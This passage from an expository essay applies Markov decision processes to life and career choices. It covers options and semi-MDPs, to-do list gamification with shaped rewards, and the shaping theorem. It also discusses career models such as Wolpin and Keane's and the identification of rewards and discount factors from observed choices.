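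A more precise format solves that problem, but the values are still hard to estimate. If every step brings the same reward, the return is about six billion times the reward for one step. An estimate of the return must then be accurate to about one part in six billion to detect the loss from a single wasted step. A model of a life that ends can leave out the discount, but forty years still contain 12.6 billion decisions. Nobody could use the model for guidance in this form. The representation reading is unaffected, because the sum exists however many terms it has.

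### Actions that last for years

The standard answer is temporal abstraction, to which Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave a precise form. They call a long action an *option*. Their examples include picking up an object, going to lunch and travelling to a distant city. An option consists of three things:

- an initiation set, the states in which the option is available
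- a policy, which selects the smaller actions while the option lasts
- a termination condition, which gives the probability of stopping in each state

"Go to graduate school" fits this definition. It is available to people with an offer of a place, its policy covers years of reading, experiments and exams, and it ends when the student graduates or leaves. Modelling a student who intends to give up after seven years requires a slightly more general option, whose termination condition can depend on everything that has happened since it began.

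Sutton and colleagues prove that an MDP with a fixed set of options, each of which runs until it terminates, is a *semi-Markov decision process*. This is a decision process whose actions can take different amounts of time. The Bellman equation needs only one change. If option o lasts k steps and ends in state s′, then:

v(s) = max over o of E[ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏv(s′) ]

The rewards received along the way are r₁ to rₖ, and E is the average over everything uncertain, including k. The value of the final state is multiplied by γ once for every step the option has taken, so using a long option doesn't reduce the discount on a distant reward. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) uses the same equation with a fixed k for robots that carry out 50 commands a second. Grouping the commands leaves fewer decisions between an action and the single reward at the end of an attempt.

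In the earlier example of work and study, "study until qualified" can be a single option. Each year of study has a reward of −1 and leads to qualification with probability 0.5, the discount factor is 0.8, and the qualified state is worth 25. The expected discounted reward from the years of study is −(1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + …) = −1.67, because each further year is half as likely as the one before and counts 0.8 times as much. The qualified state adds an expected discounted value of 25 × (0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + …) = 16.67. The option is therefore worth 16.67 − 1.67 = 15, the same as in the year-by-year calculation. Studying takes two years on average, but a course of exactly two years would be worth only −1.8 + 0.64 × 25 = 14.2. A model of graduate school therefore needs the probabilities of finishing early or late as well as the average duration.

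Options can make planning much faster. Sutton and colleagues show this on a grid of four rooms connected by hallways. Their planning method starts with rough values for all cells, then updates every cell with the Bellman equation in repeated rounds. With single moves, correct values spread from the goal by one cell per round. With options that lead from anywhere in a room to one of its exits, two rounds were enough to find the best policy for the whole grid. At one step per round, a reward forty years away would need 12.6 billion rounds to affect today's decision, but only ten if a career consists of four-year options. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of such methods, also notes that hundreds of small steps may shrink to a handful of decisions.

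The small steps still matter because they determine an option's reward and where it leads, and planning requires knowing both. A robot can estimate them by grasping an object a thousand times and averaging the results. Most people go to graduate school once, so they have to rely on other people's records, as yearly career models do. Sutton and colleagues also describe methods that learn about an option from fragments of relevant experience, even if the learner never selects that option. A summer job in a laboratory can teach someone about the similar parts of a doctorate, but little about other parts, such as writing a thesis.

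### Finishing or reconsidering

A student who treats graduate school as one action can still leave before finishing. At every step, she can compare the value of continuing with the value of choosing a new option from her present state, and switch if the second is higher. Sutton and colleagues prove that this never lowers the expected return and raises it whenever there is some chance of a switch. The comparison includes only future rewards, so fees she has already paid don't affect it, but credits she has earned do if they change what she can do next.

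In one example, a traveller crosses an open area using options that lead to fixed landmarks. Going all the way to each landmark takes 600 steps. Switching to another option before reaching the landmark cuts the corners and takes 474 steps, close to the 425 of the best possible route. This improvement needs almost no extra computation because the planner has already worked out the values.

The freedom to switch also affects which options are worth starting. *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) separates the two effects in a small grid task where each step gives a reward of −1. The table gives the expected number of steps to the goal.

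| Policy optimised for | Agent must finish each subtask | Agent may switch at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing each subtask | 12 | 11 |
| Switching freely | 14 | 8 |

An agent that is allowed to switch subtasks before finishing them saves only one step if it keeps a policy designed for finishing. A policy designed for switching saves three more. The agent does worst when it chooses subtasks as if it could leave them and then has to finish them. A student is in this position if she starts a doctorate because she can leave after a year, and then finds that her visa depends on staying.

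Liu and Jing prove that letting an agent switch subtasks does no harm when there is one level of subtasks and the policy for choosing among them is optimal given how the agent originally carries them out. With more levels, switching can do harm because subtasks may have different rewards from the task they serve. In practice, the cube robot carries out eight commands before it plans again. Dong and colleagues found that planning after every four commands worked about as well, while waiting for sixteen worked worse.

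### Goals and limited computation

In *Resource-rational models of human goal pursuit*, Prystawski, Mohnert and colleagues (2020) note that an agent with unlimited computing power would not need subgoals, because it could choose the sequence of actions with the highest expected utility. They suggest that people set goals because the full problem is too large to solve. In their example, a person can divide the problem of living a good life into quenching her thirst and then thinking about what to do next. Once she has the first goal, she can ignore nearly everything except the nearest drinking fountain, and replace a long plan with a simple rule such as "walk towards it and go round obstacles".

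In *Causality in the human niche*, Lange and Kording (2025) similarly link the human habit of thinking in coarse units of space and time to limited attention and working memory, and to human goals, which are also coarse and made up of parts.

Prystawski and colleagues tested how well people pursue a goal in a simulated farm on an alien planet. Participants had ten rounds to bring five measurements close to a target while using as few resources as possible. They could see all the current values and how each input affected the farm, and nothing was random. The score combined the remaining distance from the target with the resources used, so lower was better. The 111 people in the analysis had a median score of 116.0, compared with 4.7 for an optimal planner. They typically changed two inputs at a time, while the optimal planner changed four.

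Models with limited attention, limited planning or both described the participants' behaviour far better than the optimal model did. The median score was 112.0 for participants who best fitted the limited-attention model, in which a person ignores some connections but plans to the deadline. It was 161.6 for those who best fitted the limited-planning model, in which a person considers every connection but looks only one round ahead. If this pattern extends to careers, a rough model of the next twenty years may be more useful than a detailed model of the next year.

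The experiment supports the premise that people can't plan exactly even in a small, fully visible problem. It doesn't show that setting subgoals helps, because every participant received the same kind of goal and the models didn't generate subgoals. Prystawski and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have divided up the task anyway, and that real goals usually involve much more uncertainty.

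### Who supplies the subgoals of a life

Engineers supply a robot's goals and decide how its actions are grouped. Dong and colleagues chose the task, wrote the rule for success and decided how many commands to group together. Sutton and colleagues built the options for leaving a room by hand. They also show how a learner can improve an option that has been given a subgoal. The designer assigns a value to each state in which the option may end, such as 1 for the intended exit and 0 for the others, and the learner looks for the policy that maximises this value plus the rewards along the way. Sutton and colleagues take the subgoals as given, though, and their conclusion lists the source of subgoals among the open questions.

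Institutions supply many of the long actions in a career. A medical school has entry requirements, a curriculum and final exams, which correspond closely to an initiation set, a policy and a termination condition. Ready-made options save a lot of thought, but they also limit which lives a person considers. When Sutton and colleagues moved the goal from a hallway to the middle of a room, the planner needed single moves as well as the exit options, because those options all ended in hallways. Someone who chooses only among established degrees and professions may similarly overlook a life that no standard course leads to.

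Subgoals can also displace the goal they serve. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* warns that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game. Options avoid this by using the subgoal's value only to determine how to carry out the option, and the original reward to determine whether to choose it. Similarly, a student can let grades guide how she studies without treating the prospect of good grades as a reason to take the degree.

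This solution requires an original reward that doesn't come from the subgoals. The robot has one, because the cube either leaves the table or doesn't. A person who decided at sixteen to become a doctor can check whether each exam brings her closer to that, but to judge whether medicine was a good aim, she needs some way of judging the life it belongs to. Quenching thirst is a convenient example because it serves almost any life, so she can make it a subgoal before knowing which life she prefers. Medicine serves some lives and rules out others, so making it a subgoal already partly decides which life to pursue, the question the subgoal was supposed to simplify.

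## Finishing a to-do list

People who know their goals, and roughly how much each matters to them, may still not act on them, often because the effort comes now and the benefit later. *Cognitive prostheses for goal achievement* (Lieder, Chen, Krueger and Griffiths, 2019) presents a method that uses an MDP to find the best plan for a list of tasks, then attaches points to each task so that the best choice in the long run is also the most attractive one now. The paper reports one of the few direct tests of the guidance reading on people working towards a goal over days.

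### From a list to points

The state records which tasks the person has finished. At each step, the person either does one of the remaining tasks or stops. Each task has a negative reward for the effort, and the task that completes a goal also earns a reward equal to the goal's value. Because the state includes every finished task, a Markov reward can express a goal that requires several tasks.

Suppose a student has three tasks. She can apply for a scholarship by filling in a form, at an effort cost of 2, and writing an essay, at a cost of 6. The application is worth 20 to her, but only when both are done. She could also tidy her bookshelf, which she mildly enjoys, for a reward of 1. Stopping brings 0, and the discount factor is 0.9 per task. Working backwards from the empty list gives the value V* of each state under the best policy:

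| Unfinished tasks | Best next step | V* |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stop | 0 |
| Shelf | Shelf | 1 |
| Essay | Essay | 14 |
| Form | Form | 18 |
| Essay, shelf | Essay | 14.9 |
| Form, shelf | Form | 18.9 |
| Form, essay | Form | 10.6 |
| Form, essay, shelf | Form | 11.41 |

For example, with the form and the essay left, doing the form first is worth −2 + 0.9 × 14 = 10.6, while doing the essay first is worth 10.2 because the larger effort comes sooner.

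The points for moving from state s to state s′ are the discounted value of the new state minus the value of the old one:

f = γV*(s′) − V*(s)

At the start, the student's options look like this:

| First step | Reward now | Points | Reward plus points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | −2 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Essay | −6 | 5.60 | −0.40 |
| Shelf | 1 | −1.87 | −0.87 |
| Stop | 0 | −11.41 | −11.41 |

If she considers only the immediate reward, she tidies the shelf and then stops, for a return of 1. When the points are added to that reward, she does the form, then the essay, then the shelf, for a return of 11.41. She doesn't have to plan ahead because the points already take later rewards into account.

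This works in every MDP. By the Bellman equation, the best action's reward plus the discounted value of the next state equals V*(s), so subtracting V*(s) leaves 0 for the best action and a negative number for every worse one. If outcomes are uncertain, this holds on average.

However, the points alone can mislead. The form is the better first step, but the essay earns more points because it takes more effort. To choose correctly, the student has to add the points to the reward or see the total.

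Once the form is done, finishing the essay brings an immediate reward of 14 but −14 points. The points count the scholarship's value in advance, and completing the application takes that amount back. A user could easily mistake this for a penalty on finishing. *Optimal to-do list gamification* (Stojcheski, Felso and Lieder, 2020) avoids the problem by adding an automatic last step, after all the tasks, at which the goal's reward arrives.

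### Why the points leave the best plan unchanged

Points can easily encourage the wrong behaviour, like the rewards that made it best for the marathon runner to alternate between slow and fast days. In 1999, the computer scientists Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved a result that rules out such loopholes, the *shaping theorem*. Adding extra rewards to an MDP (reward shaping) is certain to preserve its best policies, whatever its other rewards and its transition probabilities, if and only if the extra rewards have the form

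f = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ, the *potential*, assigns one number to each state.

The "if" part follows from adding up the points along a plan. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second, after discounting, γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The terms for s₁ cancel, and so do those for every later state. If the final state has a potential of zero, or if the task never ends and discounting shrinks the last term to zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. Every plan that starts in s₀ loses this same amount, which is 11.41 for the student. The plan "form, essay, shelf" falls from 11.41 to 0 and "shelf, form, essay" from 10.54 to −0.87, so the gap between them stays at 0.87. The "only if" part means that any other system of points can make a worse policy look best in some MDP.

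Any potential is safe in this sense, even a rough guess at the value of each state. If the potential is V*, looking one step ahead is also enough to find the best plan. With a rough guess, a careful planner still finds the best plan, but a short-sighted person may not.

### Four experiments

Lieder and colleagues first tested the principle in a game. They recruited 200 people online and analysed data from 186, leaving out the fastest responders and the lowest scorers. In each of 24 rounds, a participant flew a plane between six cities, and each flight brought a profit or a loss. After every flight, the round had a one in six chance of ending, which corresponds to a discount factor of 5/6. To find the best route unaided, a participant had to plan four flights ahead and accept losses on the way.

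One group saw the true profits. For the other three, the researchers changed the displayed profits but still scored everyone by the true ones. The median score per round was −18.75 for the group that saw the true profits and +5.00 for the group given optimal points. Points from an approximate value function also helped, though less. The fourth group received 50 extra points for each flight towards the most profitable city and lost nothing for flying away from it. This rule violates the shaping theorem and made a poor shortcut look better than the best route. The fourth group did not do significantly better than the group that saw the true profits.

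The second experiment, with 316 participants after exclusions, used the same game at a tenth of the scale and showed the points as stars. Without help, players had a median loss of $0.73 per round. They had a median gain of $0.42 when the displayed profits included the points, and $0.17 when the stars showed profit and points added together. When the stars showed only the points, players had to do the addition themselves, and their median loss was $0.50, not significantly better than with no help. Players benefited from a correct plan only when the display did the addition for them.

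The third experiment came closer to ordinary life. Participants had ten days to write five essays and earned $20 if they finished all five. Of the 111 who created an account, some saw a plain list, some saw the same number of points for every essay, and the rest saw optimal points, displayed either as points or as virtual dollars. The shares who finished everything were:

| Display | Participants | Finished all five essays |
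|---|---|---|
| No points | 29 | 58.6% |
| Equal points | 28 | 53.6% |
| Optimal points | 28 | 78.6% |
| Optimal points shown as dollars | 26 | 92.3% |

The two groups with optimal points combined finished significantly more often than the other two combined (85.2% against 56.1%). The groups are small, and the difference between points and virtual dollars could be due to chance. Optimal points helped mostly by getting people started, raising the share who completed a first essay from about 60% to 87%. Of everyone who completed a first essay, 95% went on to finish.

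Everyone in this experiment already knew that the bonus required all five essays, so the points helped people carry out a plan whose merits were clear rather than revealing a better goal. The fourth experiment tested whether points also help people choose between projects. The researchers offered 200 people two projects of five essays each, with about the same amount of work. One paid $20 and the other $1. The optimal points were positive for the first project and negative for the second, since participants could earn more by spending the time on other online work. A comparison group received points in proportion to each essay's length.

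| Points | Worked on the $1 project | Average essays written for it | Finished the $20 project |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6% | 1.00 | 34.9% |
| By length | 41.9% | 1.47 | 37.2% |
| Optimal | 11.1% | 0.38 | 42.2% |

Optimal points clearly reduced the work people wasted on a bad project. The share who finished the valuable project also rose, but not by a statistically significant amount, so the experiment does not show that the points helped people achieve more on it. One objection is that such a system manipulates its users. Lieder and colleagues reply that it leaves people free to choose any task, and participants with optimal points did not report significantly less autonomy or more intrusion than the others.

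### Lists of realistic length

The state has to record which tasks are finished, so n tasks give 2ⁿ states. Stojcheski and colleagues report that a standard exact method took 193 seconds for a list of just 16 tasks.

They plan on two levels, first choosing an order for the goals and then an order for the tasks within each goal. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (Consul, Heindrich and colleagues, 2021) describes people planning in a similar way, by setting a goal and then working out the path to it. Splitting the plan reduces the number of states for five goals with eight tasks each from 2⁴⁰ to 2⁵ + 5 × 2⁸ = 1,312. Within a goal, the method takes the task with the nearest deadline first, and any order will do if there are no deadlines. With these shortcuts, it solved ten lists totalling 800 tasks in 191 seconds.

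The shortcuts have a price. Stojcheski and colleagues give an example with two goals of equal worth:

| Task | Duration | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Goal 1, first task | 1 | 1 |
| Goal 1, second task | 3 | 6 |
| Goal 2, first task | 2 | 3 |
| Goal 2, second task | 4 | 10 |

Someone who alternates between the goals meets all four deadlines. The two-level method finishes one goal before starting the other, so it misses at least one deadline.

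The nearest-deadline rule can also go wrong when a person can't finish everything on time. Suppose a ten-hour task is due in one hour and a one-hour task is due in two. Following the rule and starting with the long task makes both nine hours late. Starting with the short task makes the long one ten hours late but gets the short one done on time, which is better in this model because the penalty grows with total lateness.

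*Optimal To-Do List Gamification for Long Term Planning* (Consul, Stojcheski and colleagues, 2021) addresses lists that are too long for the time available. Its version allows several levels of subgoals, marks some as essential, and can advise a user to drop a goal. In one example, a goal worth 5,000 is due in 50 units of time but needs 505. The software schedules two other goals, worth 1,000 and 500, and then recommends stopping.

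A version with 576 tasks in nine goals ran within the web server's 30-second limit. In 28 test cases, a simulated worker who always took the task with the most points did as well using the method's points as using exactly computed ones. But the researchers designed these cases by hand, and none had more than 19 tasks. The simulated worker also completed every task in exactly the estimated time, which real users rarely do.

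The model partly allows for this. Both versions treat durations as random and multiply the user's estimates by 1.39, a figure from older research on how much people underestimate the time tasks take. However, they assume that anyone who starts a task will finish it. That may be close enough for an essay, but a student can abandon a thesis after a year.

### Points for habits and attention

Later field experiments applied the same idea to smaller, more frequent choices. Lieder, Chen and colleagues (*Gamification of Behavior Change*, 2024) tested a chatbot that encouraged people to drink water at a fixed moment each day. The state is the strength of the habit, s, between 0 and 1. Drinking raises it to s + 0.1 × (1 − s), and forgetting lowers it to 0.9s. The effort of drinking is 1 − s, so it shrinks as the habit grows. Before scaling, the points for drinking are also 1 − s, so they cancel the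 effort, just as the student's best task had a total of 0. With a maximum of 13 points, someone who had drunk water on two of the past seven days earned 9 points for drinking and lost 4 for forgetting.

People who received points reported drinking on an average of 14.71 of the intervention's 21 days, compared with 11.64 for people who received the same reminders and praise without points. Afterwards, the groups no longer differed in how often they drank, and the habit had grown no stronger with points than without. *Gamification of Behavior Change* also relied on participants' own answers, and the chatbot awarded points for answering yes, which weakens the evidence.

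The app in *Optimal feedback improves behavioral focus during self-regulated computer-based work* (Wirzberger, Lado and colleagues, 2024) avoids that problem by monitoring which programs and websites a person uses. The user first chooses a task, then loses 2.5 points for getting distracted and 1.3 more for every seven seconds of staying distracted, and earns 1.0 for returning to work. Users can't gain points by repeatedly drifting off and coming back, because they lose at least 1.5 points each time. In a field experiment over several days, the app's users were more focused and reported more motivation and self-control. An earlier eight-day trial with 99 people, *How to navigate everyday distractions*, also found higher productivity with such feedback, but dropout differed between the groups, which makes the comparison less reliable.

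### Numbers the software takes as given

In the essay experiments, the researchers set the value of each project in dollars, but the user of a private to-do list has to supply these values. If the student in the first example mistakenly values the scholarship application at 8 instead of 20, the best plan by the same calculation is to tidy the shelf and forget the application. The shaping theorem guarantees only that the points won't lead her away from the best plan for the rewards she entered, so it doesn't correct her mistake.

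The value assigned to free time also determines which goals are worth pursuing. Stojcheski and colleagues set it to a small positive constant, which they call arbitrary, and leave measuring how much people value leisure to future work. In the example by Consul and colleagues, stopping scored 10.11 and the best task of the hopeless goal scored 7.0, so a lower value for leisure could have reversed the advice.

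One of Stojcheski and colleagues' sample lists belongs to a student with three goals. Taking part in a seminar is worth 500, learning the mathematics of machine learning 1,000, and a master's degree in machine learning 5,000. The software lengthens her three-hour estimate for a set of exercises to four hours and eleven minutes, gives the exercises 686 points and puts them at the top of the day's list. Reading the exam regulations for the degree is further down, with 619 points. Whether to take the degree is a life-scale decision, but the software uses a single number that she typed in as the degree's value, so it can schedule the reading but can't help her make that decision.

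## Choosing a job and an occupation

Economists who model careers take much of the value of a degree from the labour market instead of relying on a student's own figure. In their simplest models, the reward for a year is the wage, which leaves open whether wages make a career good.

### Jobs, careers and starting over

In 1999 the economist Derek Neal published a model of a young worker who can change jobs within a career or change careers altogether. QuantEcon's *Job Search VII*, a lecture in computational economics, presents it in textbook form. A career is a general field, such as nursing, and a job is a position with a particular employer. The wage is the sum of a career part, θ, and a job part, ε. In each period the worker has three options:

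- *stay put*, which keeps both θ and ε
- *new job*, which keeps θ and draws a new ε at random
- *new life*, which draws both at random

The state is the pair (θ, ε), and the Bellman equation compares the three options in order:

v(θ, ε) = max { θ + ε + γv(θ, ε), θ + E[ε′] + γE[v(θ, ε′)], E[θ′] + E[ε′] + γE[v(θ′, ε′)] }

In the standard version, θ and ε each take one of 50 evenly spaced values from 0 to 5, all equally likely. This gives 2,500 states. A fresh start pays 5 on average, and the best possible wage is 10. The discount factor is 0.95. Solving the equation for this value and for 0.99 gives the following rules:

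| | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep any career with θ of at least | 3.98 | 4.49 |
| In such a career, change jobs until ε is at least | 4.18 | 4.59 |
| In a weaker career, start a new life unless the wage is at least | 8.06 | 9.08 |
| Median number of periods before settling | 7 | 14 |

The worker always keeps a good enough career but may give up even the best job. Suppose two workers both earn 7.04. The first has the best possible job (ε = 5) in a mediocre career (θ = 2.04), and the second has a mediocre job (ε = 2.04) in the best possible career (θ = 5). If the first worker stays put for ever, the return is 7.04 ÷ 0.05 = 141. A new life is worth 160, although its first wage will average only 5. The second worker can keep the excellent career and look for a better job, which is worth 182. The difference arises because a worker can change jobs without changing careers, but can't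 change careers without giving up the job. The wage alone would be a poor state, since these two workers earn the same but should do different things.

With a discount factor of 0.95, a new life has a 6% chance of producing a career and job that are both worth keeping, and an 18% chance of producing a good career with a job that still needs replacing. Otherwise the worker starts again. Daisuke Oyama, an economist at the University of Tokyo, simulated 25,000 careers that began in the worst state. The workers took 8.4 periods on average to settle, with a median of 7. With a discount factor of 0.99, the average rose to 16.9. More patient workers search for longer because they give more weight to the later wages from a good match.

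The model explains why people often try several fields when they are young and then move between employers in one field. But it does so by leaving out a great deal. Workers learn nothing from failed careers about how the next one will go, and experience never raises their wage. A worker of fifty has the same options as one of twenty, and the sum does not account for a preference for wages that rise over time.

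### Choosing the next step

"New life" is also an odd action, because nobody can simply pick a career. A school-leaver can apply for a course or accept an offer, and each step leads to further choices. *Stop worrying so much about the long-term*, by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers with social impact, recommends concentrating on the next step instead of planning a working life. People at the start of a career know little about the available jobs or which ones would suit them. Opportunities and people's priorities also change within a few years, and a detailed plan can make someone slow to notice a better option.

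This is good advice, but it isn't an objection to MDPs. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, rather than a fixed sequence of jobs, so the person only has to carry out the next step. The Bellman equation also includes the value of keeping options open, because the person picks the best action in the next state after learning what that state is.

For example, suppose an apprenticeship leads to one occupation, which is equally likely to be worth 14 or 6 to a particular person. A degree leads to a choice between two such occupations, and she learns what each is worth to her before choosing. Every occupation is worth 10 on average. The apprenticeship is therefore worth 10, but the degree is worth 0.75 × 14 + 0.25 × 6 = 12, because she gets 6 only if both occupations are worth 6 to her. Comparing the average values of the occupations would miss this difference of 2.

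Career capital, 80,000 Hours' term for the skills and connections that improve later options, corresponds to the value of the state a step leads to. The medical school decision, which the organisation treats as an exception, also fits the model. It depends mainly on whether someone wants to be a doctor, since most of the value of that step comes from one career path.

The value of the next state still depends on everything that may follow, so a person can't calculate the 12 without some idea of the 14 and the 6. "Build career capital" is a rule of thumb for people who can't make that calculation. An MDP shows why the rule is sensible, but not how much capital a particular job would build.

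### Five choices a year

A more realistic model lets people build up skills one year at a time. The best-known example is in *The Career Decisions of Young Men* (Wolpin and Keane, 1995), a working paper that the *Journal of Political Economy* published in 1997. *Structural models for policy-making* (Eisenhauer, Gabler and colleagues, 2021) re-estimates the model from the original data, reproduces its main results, and describes the model as a standard MDP.

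A man makes one decision a year from age 16 to 65. He can work in a blue-collar occupation, work in a white-collar occupation, serve in the military, attend school or stay at home. The state contains:

- his age and his years of schooling
- his years of experience in each of the three kinds of work
- what he did last year
- which of four *types* he belongs to, where a type is a lasting set of abilities and tastes
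- this year's *shocks*, random changes in what each alternative offers him

For example, a man of 20 might have left school at 18 and done blue-collar work since. He would have 12 years of schooling, two years of blue-collar experience and no other work experience. If he returns to school for a year, his schooling rises to 13 years and his work experience stays the same. Nobody fails a grade in this model, so the next state is certain apart from the shocks.

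Work brings a wage plus a non-money reward, which covers whatever else makes the occupation attractive or unpleasant. School and home bring only non-money rewards. The reward for school depends on type and age, and is reduced by tuition fees after high school and by a cost of re-enrolling after time away. Both would apply to the man of 20. The model expresses all these rewards in dollars, so a distaste for classrooms can offset part of a future salary.

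This state greatly condenses a man's history. By the last decision, at 65, he has made 49 earlier choices, with about 1.8 × 10³⁴ possible sequences. The model records only last year's choice and the number of years he spent on each alternative, and there are fewer than 300,000 possible combinations of those year counts. A computer can therefore work backwards from 65 to 16, although Eisenhauer and colleagues report that solving the model once often takes several minutes and that estimation requires thousands of solutions.

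The data come from the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1979, which interviewed the same Americans repeatedly. The sample of white men who turned 16 between 1977 and 1981 shrinks from 1,373 at age 16 to 256 at age 26. The model's 88 parameters are estimated by finding the values that make the observed choices and wages most probable. In the new estimates, men discount the future by 6% a year. An extra year of schooling raises white-collar wages by about 6% and blue-collar wages by 2%.

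Wolpin and Keane concluded that an extended version of the model fits the data on schooling, work, occupations and wages very well and forecasts later work and wages reasonably well. Eisenhauer and colleagues found that 10,000 simulated men closely matched the real ones in average wages and in the share doing blue-collar work at each age. These results are impressive for a model with five actions, but fitting the data well is a fairly easy test when the same data were used to estimate 88 parameters. The men in the sample are also no older than 26, so the model has to extrapolate the other 39 years of decisions, which affect every earlier choice.

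Such a model is mainly useful for predicting how people would respond to policies that nobody has tried. Eisenhauer and colleagues repeated the original simulated experiment, which lowers the cost of college by $2,000 a year. Average schooling rose by 0.65 years and the college graduation rate by 13 percentage points. The high school graduation rate also rose by 4 points, although the subsidy doesn't pay for high school. The simulated men look ahead, so more of them finish high school when a diploma leads to a cheaper degree.

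These predictions use the most likely parameters. When Eisenhauer and colleagues considered every set of parameters that the data could not reject at the 90% level, the effect on schooling ranged from 0.15 to 1.10 years. A government relying on the best estimate would subsidise men of type 2, whose schooling would rise by 0.81 years. A cautious government that compares worst cases would instead subsidise type 1, who gain least on the best estimate but gain at least 0.18 years under every set of parameters considered. An MDP with known probabilities doesn't determine whether to go by the best estimate or the worst case when the probabilities themselves are uncertain. A student who uses such estimates to plan her own career has the same problem.

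### What is settled at sixteen

Wolpin and Keane find that about 90% of the variance in lifetime utility comes from differences that already exist at age 16. In MDP terms, most of the variation is in the value of each man's starting state, and only about 10% comes from later shocks.

The types differ widely in schooling and work. In the estimates by Eisenhauer and colleagues, men of type 1 complete more than 16 years of schooling on average and spend about 35 years in white-collar work. Men of type 3 complete about 12 years of schooling and work for about 44 years, split equally between white-collar and blue-collar occupations.

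Rust (2013), in *The Limits of Inference with Theory*, discusses an objection by the economist Paul Frijters. The model treats yearly shocks as independent, so a good or bad shock doesn't last. Frijters argued that if men's fortunes in the data do last, the model has to attribute this to fixed types, and the result follows from a technical assumption. Rust replies that the model has other sources of persistence, such as schooling and work experience. He adds that the original paper warned against concluding that behaviour makes no difference or that genes determine most of the inequality. In a later study, Keane and Wolpin traced the differences to age 14, not to birth.

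Rust is right that one lucky year can have lasting effects, because it may draw a man into an occupation where he then gains experience. But a weaker form of Frijters's point still holds. If a man injures his back at 23 or discovers a talent for selling at 25, his earning power changes permanently, but the model has no variable for that change and can only treat him as having been a different type all along. The figure of 90% could therefore be too high, and re-estimating the model with the same assumption doesn't test whether it is.

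The calculation compares men who all follow the best policy for their type. It measures how much their lives differ when everyone chooses well, not how much a man would lose by choosing badly, so the result also doesn't mean that career choices hardly matter.

### Different rewards behind the same choices

Economists can observe wages, but they have to infer non-monetary rewards and discount factors from people's choices. This is difficult because many sets of rewards can explain the same pattern of choices.

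People in the same recorded state often choose differently, so the standard models include a random shock to each option that the person sees but the economist doesn't. Under the usual assumption about the shocks' distribution, the log odds of choosing one option over another equal the difference between their values. If 73% of people study and 27% work, studying must be worth about 1 more than working, in units set by the size of the shocks.

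In the earlier example of work and study, unqualified work has a reward of 2, qualified work has a reward of 5, and a year of study succeeds half the time. If 73% of unqualified people study each year, an economist's estimate of how pleasant or unpleasant they find studying depends on the discount factor. The last column gives the share who would study if the reward for qualified work rose permanently to 6.

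| Discount factor | Reward for a year of study | Share who study now | Share after the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 73% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 2.16 | 73% | 80% |
| 0.8 | −0.37 | 73% | 85% |
| 0.95 | −13.02 | 73% | 89% |

In the first row, people never think about the future and study because they enjoy it, while in the last they hate studying but do it to get the job. All four rows fit the observed choices perfectly, so we can't tell which is right from data on who studies and who works, however much we collect.

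Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, prove that this problem is general. If an economist fixes the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks, and the present and future rewards for one reference option, exactly one set of rewards for the other options fits the data. If the economist changes any of these assumptions, a different set of rewards fits equally well. In particular, a model in which people don't plan ahead can always fit the data as well as one in which they do.

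Even a known discount factor isn't enough. Rust (2003), in *Inverse Problems and Nonparametric Identification of Dynamic Structural Models*, restates a theorem he had published in 1994. If the rewards u(x, a) explain people's choices, then so do

u(x, a) + k(x) − γE[k(x′)]

where k can assign any number to each state x, and the average is over the next state x′. In the example, let the discount factor be 0.8, and let k be 10 for the qualified state and 0 for the unqualified one. The reward for study falls from −1 to −5, and the reward for qualified work rises from 5 to 7. Studying until qualified is still worth 15 and a year of work followed by the best policy is still worth 14, so people behave exactly as before. An observer can't tell a mild dislike of studying followed by a good job from a strong dislike followed by an excellent one.

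The added term has the same form as the points in the to-do list, with k in place of −Φ. Such points are safe in a to-do list because they leave the best plan unchanged. For the same reason, someone trying to work out rewards from behaviour cannot distinguish between rewards that differ only by such a term.

In practice, researchers usually assume a plausible discount factor, such as 0.95, or choose formulas for the rewards that happen to make it possible to estimate the discount factor (Abbring and Daljord, *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, 2018). Wolpin and Keane's model takes the second approach. Its shocks affect wages in a way that the theorems above don't cover exactly, and observed wages determine part of the reward. Still, Magnac and Thesmar remark that it is unclear how models of this kind are identified, that is, which features of the data determine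 which parameters. The estimate that men discount the future by 6% a year depends on the chosen formulas as well as on the men's behaviour.

The discount factor also affects policy predictions. When Eisenhauer and colleagues raised it and kept their other estimates the same, the predicted effect of the tuition subsidy first grew, because people cared more about later wages. It then shrank, because very patient people would finish their degrees without the subsidy.

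The last column of the table suggests a better approach. If an economist sees the pay of qualified workers rise and the share who study go up to 85%, a discount factor of 0.8 fits and the other three don't. This works because the pay rise changes what studying leads to but not what studying is like. Abbring and Daljord prove that this strategy narrows the discount factor to a limited number of possible values, but not always to one. They extend the result to models with a last period, including career models. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, a more recent paper, instead restricts the shape of the reward function.

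 That paper (2025) applies the idea to situations in which several decision makers respond to one another.

Abbring and Daljord point out that without a restriction like this, data on choices and states can't refute these models. A good fit then doesn't support the descriptive reading, because the model would have fitted whatever people did.

This is consistent with the result of Bowling and colleagues that preferences determine the rewards except for their unit, because their theorem starts from a complete ranking of histories and lotteries, whereas an economist sees only what people choose in the job market they face. Rust notes that an economist with unlimited power to experiment on people and change their beliefs could recover everything. A person thinking about her own career can get closer to this by asking herself hypothetical questions, such as whether she would still study law if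 it paid no more than teaching. Her answers may be unreliable, but they contain information that her past choices don't.

### How much of the past matters

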